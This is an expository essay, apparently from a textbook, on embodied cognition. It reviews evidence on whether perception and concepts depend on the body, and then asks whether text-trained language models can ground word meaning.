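Sight in paralysed people also seems to be a problem for the view that perception is something the body does. In 1976 John Stevens and his colleagues reported that people could still see when drugs had completely paralysed their muscles. O'Regan and Noë accept that people can see without eye movements but regard this as an exception. Viewers can pick out a named picture from a series in which each picture lasts an eighth of a second, though they may need only a few telltale features to recognise familiar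 pictures. O'Regan tested unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, which vanished whenever the viewer's eyes moved. People took hundreds of trials to learn to tell three of them apart, and often failed when a symbol then appeared half a degree from where they had learned it. This shows how much eye movements help, but the viewers did see the symbols before they could tell them apart.

Cases of brain damage provide another objection. A woman known as DF could not recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could post a card through a slanted slot almost as accurately as healthy people, but did little better than chance when asked to turn the card to match the slot without posting it. Other patients, with damage higher up in the brain, can describe an object's position and shape but reach for it clumsily. If seeing a slot's angle consisted in acting skilfully towards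 it, DF should see the angle and these patients should not.

O'Regan and Noë reply that DF is partly aware of the slot, since she uses what she sees to guide action but cannot use it in thought or speech. This fits their definition of awareness. Noë answered the reverse cases differently, by separating two abilities. Someone may be bad at reaching for a cup and still know how its look would change if they moved. But if that is right, the hand is not essential to seeing.

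### Knowledge in place of movement

Noë can answer most of these objections by saying that seeing requires practical knowledge of what movement would do, not actual movement. O'Regan and Noë had already made this point about holding a bottle. The fingers touch only parts of it, and the feeling of a whole bottle rests on "one's knowledge now as to what one can do". A paralysed person retains such knowledge, and a dreamer may be using it without input from the world.

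But the reply brings the theory closer to its opponents' view. Knowledge that a person exercises while lying still is presumably in the brain. *Knowing What?*, by Hutto, warns that enactivism loses its distinctiveness if it falls back on representations to explain practical knowledge. If the theory's defenders decline to describe what happens inside the perceiver, they face another of Block's charges, reported by Blakemore, that the theory is a new behaviourism because it omits the processes that connect sensory input with movement.

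O'Regan and Noë said they were offering a general framework, so their evidence was not meant as an ordinary test of the theory. But they made one surprising prediction. Suppose a computer tracks a viewer's eyes and makes a patch red whenever the viewer looks straight at it and green whenever the viewer looks away. After enough practice, red in the centre of vision and green at the edge should look like the same colour.

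Later experiments found weaker effects of this kind. In 2006 Aline Bompas and O'Regan trained people with colours that changed according to the direction of their eye movements. The training slightly shifted how people judged colours after moving their eyes one way or the other. In 2014 Arvid Herwig and Werner Schneider secretly changed the fineness of an object's pattern each time viewers moved their eyes to it. When viewers later saw the pattern at the edge of vision, they misjudged it as closer to what they had learned to expect at the centre. These results support sensorimotor contingencies but do not count against inner models, since a brain that learned to predict what the eyes will find next would make the same errors. Herwig and Schneider explained their result by prediction.

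### Predicting the plate

*Predictive processing* is the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its model of the world. The model estimates the sensory signals a scene would cause, compares them with the signals that arrive, and revises the estimate where they differ. Like Marr's theory, predictive processing treats perception as building an inner description, but most of the information flows the other way, from the description to the senses.

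The plate shows how this deals with inverse optics. If round plates are nineteen times as common as oval dishes in such settings, and each would produce the same ellipse equally often, the probability of a round plate is 19/20, or 95%. The viewer can then raise their head so that they look at the surface from 10 degrees higher. The two possibilities now predict different images:

| | Height divided by width, before | Prediction after the movement |
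|---|---|---|
| Round plate, tilted by 60 degrees | cos 60° = 0.50 | cos 50° = 0.64 |
| Oval dish, facing the viewer | 0.50 | 0.5 × cos 10° = 0.49 |

If the new image measures 0.64, the prediction for a plate has no error and the prediction for a dish has a large one. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing a plate as round consists partly in knowing how its outline would change with this movement. As with Gibson's moving observer, the movement settles what a still image could not. Many predictive theorists hold that people move partly to test predictions in this way.

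Anil Seth, who doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, made the link explicit in 2014. He proposed that the unseen back of a tomato seems present because the brain's model includes predictions about what the eyes would receive if the viewer moved. This keeps Noë's explanation but places the practical knowledge in an inner model. Seth also gave an account of what that knowledge consists of, which Hutto had asked for, though not the kind of account Hutto wanted.

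Theorists still disagree about whether the right brain activity would be enough for a visual experience. In 2021 a team led by Eduardo Fernández reported implanting 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. When they stimulated it, she saw points of light, and when they used several electrodes together, she could identify some letters. No letter was in front of her eyes, so moving them would not have brought one into better view. O'Regan and Noë could say that the current revived skills she had acquired while she could see, but her seeing the letters did not depend on any exploration at the time.

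## Whether concepts depend on the senses and movement

The blind woman's implant suggests that the brain's visual areas can do some of their work without the eyes. Many embodied theorists similarly hold that when people think about something or understand a word, the brain reuses its circuits for seeing, hearing and moving, even if the eyes and limbs are idle.

In the strong version of this claim, understanding "kick" partly consists of reusing the brain circuits that move the leg, so a person without those circuits would lack part of the concept. In the weak version, the circuits make understanding quicker or richer, but a person could understand the word without them. Both versions go further than Harnad, who did not say that people reuse their senses whenever they think of a horse.

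The rival view to embodied cognition is that concepts are abstract structures, much like the symbols of symbolic AI. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Embodiment* (Masson, 2015) introduces a debate between two psychologists over these views. Arthur Glenberg holds that knowledge and thought necessarily rest on sensory and motor representations, while Bradford Mahon holds that symbolic thought is fundamental and does not depend on them.

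### Rising prices and half a watermelon

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract concepts through bodily experience. English speakers say that prices rise, although prices have no height. Lakoff and Johnson traced this to experiences such as pouring water into a glass, where the level rises as water is added. They thought people conceive of "more" partly as "up", as well as talking about it that way.

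The wording of a metaphor alone cannot show that people understand it through bodily experience, because a speaker may have learned "rise" as an ordinary word for "increase". Metaphors of sight, such as "I see your point", allow a better test. Minervino, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, point out that Lakoff and Johnson's theory predicts that people blind from birth should understand these metaphors less well than sighted people do. The few earlier studies of how blind people understand metaphor had found no difference. Lakoff and Johnson could answer that blind people understand knowing through touch, as in "grasping a point", but that would not explain how blind people understand "see".

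In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that when someone attends to part of an experience, such as the red of a watermelon's flesh, the brain stores a record of its own activity, which he called a perceptual symbol. Related records form a "simulator", which can partly re-create such experiences and combine them in new ways, so people can think about things they have never seen, such as dragons. In 2009 Ling-ling Wu and Barsalou reported that people listing the properties of a "half watermelon" mentioned the seeds and the red inside more often than people listing those of a "watermelon". This is what one would expect if people picture the fruit, since cutting it exposes the inside. But someone using only abstract facts could also work out that cutting a fruit exposes its seeds.

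### Reading "kick" in a scanner

Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, looked for brain circuits used both to move and to understand words. They scanned the brains of 14 people who silently read words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick", with 50 words of each kind. The participants did not know the purpose of the experiment and were told not to move. The researchers also scanned them while they moved their tongue, a finger or a foot.

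Arm words activated brain areas that overlapped with those for moving a finger, and leg words activated areas that overlapped with those for moving a foot. Hauk and colleagues had predicted this overlap from the principle that neurons that are often active together become connected, as when someone hears "kick" while kicking. Face words activated an area next to the one for moving the tongue, without overlapping it. The researchers suggested this was because many face words, such as "bite", involve the jaw more than the tongue.

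Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that such findings could also arise if a reader first understands "kick" through an abstract concept and activation then spreads to the motor areas. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell but did not recognise it by salivating. Defenders of the embodied view point out that brain recordings show differences between kinds of action word within about 200 milliseconds, which seems early for an after-effect. But activation can also spread quickly, so the timing does not settle the matter. In *Brain mechanisms linking language and action* (2005), Pulvermüller treated it as a further question whether understanding the words relies on the motor activity.

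The motor activity is also less reliable than the 2004 result suggests. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies in which thinking about actions consistently activated regions in and around the brain's visual motion areas, but not its motor areas.

### "Art handed you the pen"

In a 2002 study, Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to read sentences and indicate whether they made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body to press a button. "Art handed you the pen" describes movement towards the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes movement away. In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were faster when the two directions matched. The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds, and a later experiment found an effect of 170 milliseconds.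 This action-sentence compatibility effect became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for embodied theories of language.

Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large attempt to repeat it. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, published their plan in advance, recruited 1,492 people in 18 laboratories and analysed the data of 1,278. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence, and a coloured square showed them which way to move if the sentence made sense. The main measure was how long they took to lift their finger. The table gives the average times, in milliseconds, for the 903 native speakers of English.

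| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The matching response was one millisecond faster for the first kind of sentence and one millisecond slower for the second, so the differences cancelled out. Allowing for statistical error, the average effect was at most about 12 milliseconds in either direction. The researchers had decided beforehand that any effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter to the theory. No laboratory found a reliable effect, including the six that tested proficient non-native speakers.

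Morey and colleagues used an adapted version of the task, so the original version might still produce the effect. However, they report that Megan Papesh failed to find it in eight of nine experiments, including two close copies of the original. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) still counts the effect as essential evidence of embodied cognition, but notes that recent findings suggest it is unstable. A null result from 1,278 people is stronger evidence against the effect than "unstable" implies.

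Morey and colleagues caution that their result does not affect evidence from brain scans or other kinds of experiments. They are right, but a successful replication would not have proved much either. Ostarek and Bottini point out that advantages for matching items are also compatible with abstract concepts, because one abstract idea can prime another. *Sentence-based mental simulations* adds that people may respond only to the last words they read, such as "to you", and not to the meaning of the whole sentence.

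### Losing the action and keeping the word

If motor activity is part of understanding "kick", damage to the motor system should impair understanding of the word. *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs* describes evidence on both sides. Among 34 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, wasting of the motor cortex was associated with poorer understanding of action verbs but not of nouns for objects. In another study, 27 stroke patients judged whether words correctly described pictures of actions. Many had damage to motor areas, but damage to the area controlling a particular body part did not predict trouble with words for actions performed with that part.

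Researchers have also reported that people with Parkinson's disease have difficulty with action words. Ostarek and Bottini note that many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways too. A more recent study, with closely matched words and a plan fixed in advance, found no such deficit.

Brain diseases rarely affect only the motor system, so a patient who has trouble both performing actions and using words may have two separate problems. A patient who has trouble only performing actions is therefore more informative. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, describe a man known as J.R., whose motor areas wasted away over three years. He had increasing trouble performing actions, but he still recognised them as accurately and quickly as healthy people, and his understanding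 of action concepts stayed intact.

Embodied theorists can reply that such patients draw on what they have seen instead. That may be true, but theorists who say so must give up the strong claim about "kick", because a person who understands the word without motor circuits does not need those circuits for the concept.

### People born without hands

People born without hands have never had the motor circuits for some actions. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested a man and a woman born with severely shortened or missing arms. The man writes and eats with his feet but cannot use a hammer or a saw. Both participants had to decide as fast as possible whether French verbs named concrete or abstract actions. The researchers compared verbs for hand actions that each participant had performed (116 for the man, 130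 for the woman) with verbs for hand actions they had not (40 and 28). Twenty people who had performed all these actions did the same task.

If motor experience helps people understand verbs, the man and the woman should have been unusually slow or inaccurate with verbs for actions they had never performed, but they were not. An estimated 64% of the general population would show a larger advantage than the man for the verbs he had performed, and 33% a larger one than the woman. These estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 27% to 92% for him and from 4% to 75% for her. The study is therefore evidence against a large contribution from motor experience but cannot exclude a small one. The task also required little knowledge of the actions, since a person can know that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing much about how to do it.

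In 2023 Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested eight people born without arms and 27 with typical limbs. Both groups needed about the same number of video frames to recognise mimed actions such as playing the guitar. A difference appeared in a harder task, which showed the actor only as 12 moving dots at the joints. The seven participants born without arms who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for those with typical limbs, but did equally well with leg actions. The eighth, who had no legs either, did poorly with both. Inner imitation therefore seems to help people recognise actions that are hard to make out. This supports the weak claim for seeing actions, but the study did not test words. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, also found that people born with one hand made more errors than others in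 telling pictures of left and right hands apart.

None of this shows that concepts are entirely independent of the senses, because someone born without hands has still seen other people use hammers. Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend testing concepts that depend on a single sense, with colour as their main example.

### What blind people know about colour

Blind and sighted adults agree almost completely on how close words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025). *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 blind and 22 sighted people and found that activity in a region of the left temporal lobe distinguished between verbs about light, sound, the hand and the mouth equally well in both groups.

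An embodied theorist can say that blind people understand verbs for light through their other senses. "Blaze" differs from "twinkle" in intensity, and "flicker" differs from "glow" in steadiness, and sounds can differ in the same ways. Colour is harder to translate into another sense, though Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

Ostarek and Bottini report that people blind from birth often do not know what colours animals are. They have to learn this from sighted people, whose ordinary talk is an unreliable guide. But they do know that lemons tend to share a colour while cars can be any colour. Some also judge the similarity of colours so accurately that their ratings reproduce the colour wheel. Part of the visual cortex reflects which colours are alike in sighted people, whereas in blind people regions of the temporal lobe linked with language do.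 This is evidence against the idea that blind people all privately translate colours into sounds or textures.

Ostarek and Bottini conclude that re-creating sensory experience is not strictly necessary for having concepts. The conclusion is reasonable if having the concept of orange means knowing facts about the colour, such as that it lies between red and yellow and that carrots are orange. Someone who thinks the concept also includes how orange looks will say that blind people have only part of it, and no test of what they know about colours could refute this.

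### Links between abstract concepts and the senses

Mahon and Caramazza call their alternative "grounding by interaction", in which the sensory and motor systems in turn influence abstract concepts. They hold that a concept cut off from those systems would survive in an "impoverished" form. The philosopher Guy Dove defends a hybrid view, in which people use several kinds of representation. Sensory and motor circuits contribute a great deal to concepts such as "hammer", while concepts such as "democracy" rely more on language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Dove revised in 2026 describes embodied cognition as holding that mental processes "are not, or not only, computational". The "not only" version is compatible with such a mixture.

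| View | Prediction if someone loses the motor circuits for kicking | Prediction for colour concepts in people blind from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | Part of the meaning of "kick" goes too | An essential part is missing |
| Weak claim | "Kick" becomes slower or harder to understand in some tasks | Usable, but with less detail |
| Mahon and Caramazza | The concept survives but loses its link to the action | Abstract, as in sighted people, but perhaps impoverished |
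| Dove | Concrete words suffer more than abstract ones | Language does more of the work |

The evidence from patients and blind people fits the strong claim badly but does not show which of the others is right, since they all allow for small losses. Experiments that briefly occupy the senses of healthy people are more useful. In one that Ostarek and Bottini describe, 205 people judged whether words named living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The task interfered more with judgements about things that people know mainly by sight. A similar experiment with 198 people found that a hand task interfered more with judgements about things that people handle. These results favour the weak claim over the view that sensory and motor activity is only a by-product, but they do not refute Mahon and Caramazza, who expect activity in the sensory systems to affect concepts.

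Understanding whole sentences may work differently from understanding single words. People who read about an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. Many psychologists took this as a sign that readers picture the scene, but visual interference did not reliably reduce the advantage.

*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) compared blind and sighted people's concepts by asking both groups to convey words with silent gestures and to list the features of things. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for objects they could handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features for animals. One would expect this pattern if experience adds detail to concepts that people can largely acquire without it.

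Other findings complicate both the abstract and the hybrid views. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports that a region at the back of the brain represents the shapes of objects in blind as well as sighted people, so an area that normally serves vision may not need visual experience to do so. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words* reports that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", "freedom" and "rain". Blind people can perceive neither rainbows nor freedom, but their brains do not treat a rainbow simply as another abstract idea. They know about rainbows mainly from what other people say, so language can evidently convey a good deal about a sense that the learner lacks.

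## What models trained on text show

A language model trained only on text is a more extreme case than a blind adult learning about rainbows, because everything it has learned came from what people wrote. It is therefore an unintended test of how much a system can do with language but no body.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer adjusts a token's vector by mixing in numbers from earlier tokens, drawing more on some than on others. "Pen" therefore gets one vector in a sentence about toy boxes and another in a sentence about ink. The model uses the last token's final vector to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training repeatedly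 adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that control this arithmetic, to make the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The tokens are symbols, since their shapes are arbitrary, but the processing between input and output does not fit Newell and Simon's account of a physical symbol system, which stores expressions and applies rules to their shapes. A language model's weights contain no sentence such as "toy boxes are bigger than writing pens" that someone could find and delete. The computer follows exact instructions, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers, and they would be the same if the model had been trained on birdsong instead of text.

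A model that works through a problem in writing reads its own words, so the model and its text together store and rewrite expressions, much as a person doing long division does with paper. A defender of Newell and Simon could call the pair a symbol system, although nobody wrote its rules.

### Whether thinking needs symbols

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a network could not explain thought unless it contained symbols after all. Their argument was about an ability they called systematicity:

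1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A symbolic theory explains why. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions, so whatever builds one can build the other.
3. A network could represent one of these thoughts and have no way to represent the other, because its states need not have parts in common.
4. So a network either leaves systematicity unexplained or has it only because it implements a symbol system.

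Early tests of modern networks supported critics who doubted that networks could combine known words in new ways. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned "jump" on its own, along with "walk", "walk twice" and many similar commands, but they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. In 2023 the same researchers reported a network that could combine words this way after training on many small invented languages. In one test "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" called for three red circles. People got about 80% of the new combinations right, and the network did about as well.

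Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they had asked for a guarantee of systematicity. On their theory, a mind made of symbols must be systematic, whereas this network became systematic because its training rewarded it. Language models do have odd gaps. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. However, models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so the gap seems to lie in recall. People have similar gaps, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards.

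The claim that successful networks implement symbols has some support. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It works even on random tokens, so it behaves like a rule with variables. But it arose in training, and researchers can't describe most of what a large model computes as simply. Why human thought is so systematic remains a good question, but systematicity is no longer a reason to expect networks to fail.

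### Which of the critics' arguments still apply

The arguments against symbolic AI also lose some of their force when the machine changes.

| Argument | Rule-based program | Model trained only on text | Model also trained on images | Robot with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write skill down as rules | Applies | Does not apply, because nobody writes the rules | Does not apply | Does not apply |
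| A program cannot tell what is relevant | Applies once it has many facts | Applies weakly: it has no list to search but can misjudge | Applies weakly | Applies weakly, and the robot may forget what it has just done |
| Symbols mean nothing to the machine | Applies | Disputed | Disputed, but pictures link words to how things look | Disputed, but movement adds a further link |
| Plans go out of date while the world moves | Applies | Does not arise in conversation | Does not arise in conversation | Applies, and the robot copes by looking again often |

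For a model that only reads and writes, the argument about meaning is the one that matters most.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between these and what speakers use them to communicate.

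The 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages the small talk, but when a bear attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

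Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help with a bear, similar to the one in their octopus story, and its replies were useless. Today's models give sensible advice about bears. The comparison is a little unfair because the octopus had read only two people's messages, but that is a reason to think the story illustrates the limits of too little text, not of text as such. Bender and Koller had predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". If they now said that good advice about bears is no evidence of understanding, they would be abandoning that prediction and relying only on their definition of understanding.

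In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) is surprised by what ChatGPT can do and says nobody knows how it does it, but he denies that it understands. ChatGPT has only words defined by other words, and in his view these depend on words that people have grounded through their senses. He suggests that very large amounts of language help the model more than anyone expected, partly because the structure of sentences resembles the structure of what they describe.

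Harnad has retreated from his 1990 position, when he compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. But he still holds machines to his Total Turing Test, which requires them to deal with objects as well as words. A text-only model fails that test because it cannot, for example, pick out a cat in a room.

### Whether borrowed meaning counts

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree with Harnad about what grounding requires. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; journal version 2026), they separate five things that people call grounding. Four of them link a word to sensory and motor states, to other words, to what speakers have agreed on in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. They argue that these four don't answer Harnad's question because each connects one representation with another. The fifth, *referential* grounding,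 is the kind that matters because it links a representation to the thing it is about.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's life. It would richly link the word "cup" to the sight and feel of cups, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records that people left. So rich sensory links do not by themselves connect a system to the world.

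Following a common view in philosophy, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an inner state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training kept the state for that reason. Language models can get this information through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because a chain of speakers connects them to someone who has. Training on human ratings can then select the inner states that carry such information, since raters reward true answers and training keeps the states that help produce them.

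The point about testimony is strong, although a person who has never encountered uranium has at least encountered metal and heat, whereas the model has only testimony about those too. The point about selection is weaker because raters reward what they believe, so a state that tracked their opinions would survive training just as well as one that tracked the facts. It works better where the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues described a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its inner states, and when they altered those states, its predicted moves changed to match.

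Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands gives the model no new connection to the world, but training one network on sight, movement and success together may do so. One reader objected that engineers also tune simple controllers to respond successfully to their surroundings. If that is enough for reference, then very simple devices can have it, as with the arm angle of Watt's governor. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this more easily than most, because they say that having states with content does not imply having a mind or understanding language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, discusses their argument and concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

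Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that language models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected words to the world by seeing snow, visiting Paris and holding one another to account for what they say, and the model learns patterns in the resulting text. In their view, it learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, rather than learning the fact itself.

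They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims. P_human is everything an ideally careful person could conclude from reliable texts, and P_AI is everything a reader would take the model's output to mean. The answer is sound if P_AI is contained in P_human. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model outputs "Sydney", that claim lies outside P_human, and the model has hallucinated. They think such failures are built in, because the model cannot check its answers against the world.

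Floridi and his co-authors agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the links between a model's words and the world run through human writers, but they disagree about whether a link inherited this way counts. They write that "inheritance is not possession", but people do own what they inherit. They also apply their argument to images and robot sensors, which they hold only add more representations, without the experience of the world that people have. But a human brain also receives signals rather than the things themselves. If people differ from machines because they experience something when the signals arrive, then the argument is about consciousness, and no ability that a machine acquires could count against it.

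### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether something that had never sensed anything could think. He imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses or imagery, which begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He finds this conceivable, and holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out, such as the discovery that all thinking depends on a hidden process that needs the senses. He finds no good reason to rule out a pure thinker. Embodied theorists have evidence that some thinking involves the body, but not that all thinking must.

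Chalmers expects that a pure thinker could not fully grasp red, walking, or dancing, and would know space only as a mathematical structure. It could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because it would have no connection with him. If it could also read and write, other people's words would supply that connection, but its grasp of red would still be second-hand.

Chalmers argues from what he can conceive, as Descartes did, and his argument is open to the same doubt. But he has to establish much less, because the thinker he conceives of can be a machine, while Descartes's had to be able to exist without matter. He claims only that language models' lack of senses does not rule out that they think.

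Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four abilities: having motives, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say language models show that prediction needs no grounding. They argue that the other three abilities do need it, but think a digital environment can supply it. Their example is a language model with files, tools and internet access that has to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might fix other people's code for money, compare what each kind of work pays, and do more of the work that pays best.

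On this account, a text-only model is not intelligent when it merely continues text, but it may be when it works as an agent. The example is realistic, but a cooperative human has to transfer the money and get the agent past websites that block bots. To the objection that digital agents lack physical intuition, its proponents reply that intelligence does not require it. This follows from their definition of intelligence and will not persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

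### Comparing models' words with people's

Researchers can measure how closely a model's knowledge of words resembles a person's without settling what the model understands. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words, using the instructions that earlier researchers had given to thousands of people. The questions included how exciting a word is, and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso. The table counts the comparisons in which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

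| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | Pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Sight, touch, smell | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Use of the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement came out worst: writers may rarely describe how their bodies move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings fit both explanations, but only the second supports the embodied view, because more text about movement would fix the first problem.

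GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked the words exactly as people did.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
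| How easy the thing is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How far people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How far people experience it through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the 2025 study, the more closely a feature was related to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models, but only about 26% between the Google ones. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images scored almost the same on law exams and similar tests.

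Text also carries more information about the senses than one might expect. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers computers use to mix those colours, and it could then give roughly the right numbers for other names. It had learned how colours are arranged relative to one another, as some people blind from birth have. Qiu (2025) reports that predicting language alone produces human-like concepts that match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports a similar finding for models that also process images.

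Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that some mapping always exists between two sets of the same size, so a similarity in structure is too easy to find to determine what a word refers to. The colour results show what a model can learn about colour from text, but leave open whether its word "red" refers to red.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) found a larger difference between models and people in how they use what they know. The researchers asked 21 models to list what came to mind for abstract words. A person who thinks of "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people and far fewer feelings. The researchers sorted the answers by kind and compared how the mix changed from word to word in models and in people. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, whereas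 two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words for qualities such as emotion or touch, the best reached 0.76, against 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the information but do not produce it unless asked. This does not necessarily show a lack of understanding. People mention awe when they think of art because they have felt it, and a model that did the same would be imitating someone else's reasons. The comparison with groups also favours people, because ten answers from one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people.

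Together, these measurements fit the weak version of the embodied claim, that the body adds detail to concepts. They are hard to reconcile with the strong version, unless its defenders say that a model can rate words for pleasantness much as people do and still have no concepts.

### Proofs without a body

Mathematics is a better test of reasoning than word ratings, because imitation is not enough to prove something new. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while people had proved it only in two and three dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

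Symbolic programs still have a part in this work. Lean, for example, checks proofs that mathematicians write in a formal language. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, whatever P and Q are about. A small core program checks every step by form alone, without using the meaning of the symbols, as in the formal logic that Newell and Simon drew on.

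Their Logic Theorist both searched for proofs and followed the formal rules. Now a network usually searches and a symbolic program checks the result. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, so in that case Lean verified a proof that had already been found. Lean can also help find proofs. AlphaProof, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, improved by attempting huge numbers of formal problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had spent 24 days producing a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof about 15,000 pages long. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

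Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. If someone wrote "some" where the conjecture has "every", Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A person, or a model that has learned how people use these words, has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Harnad's question about what connects symbols with their meaning therefore comes up again, even in formal mathematics.

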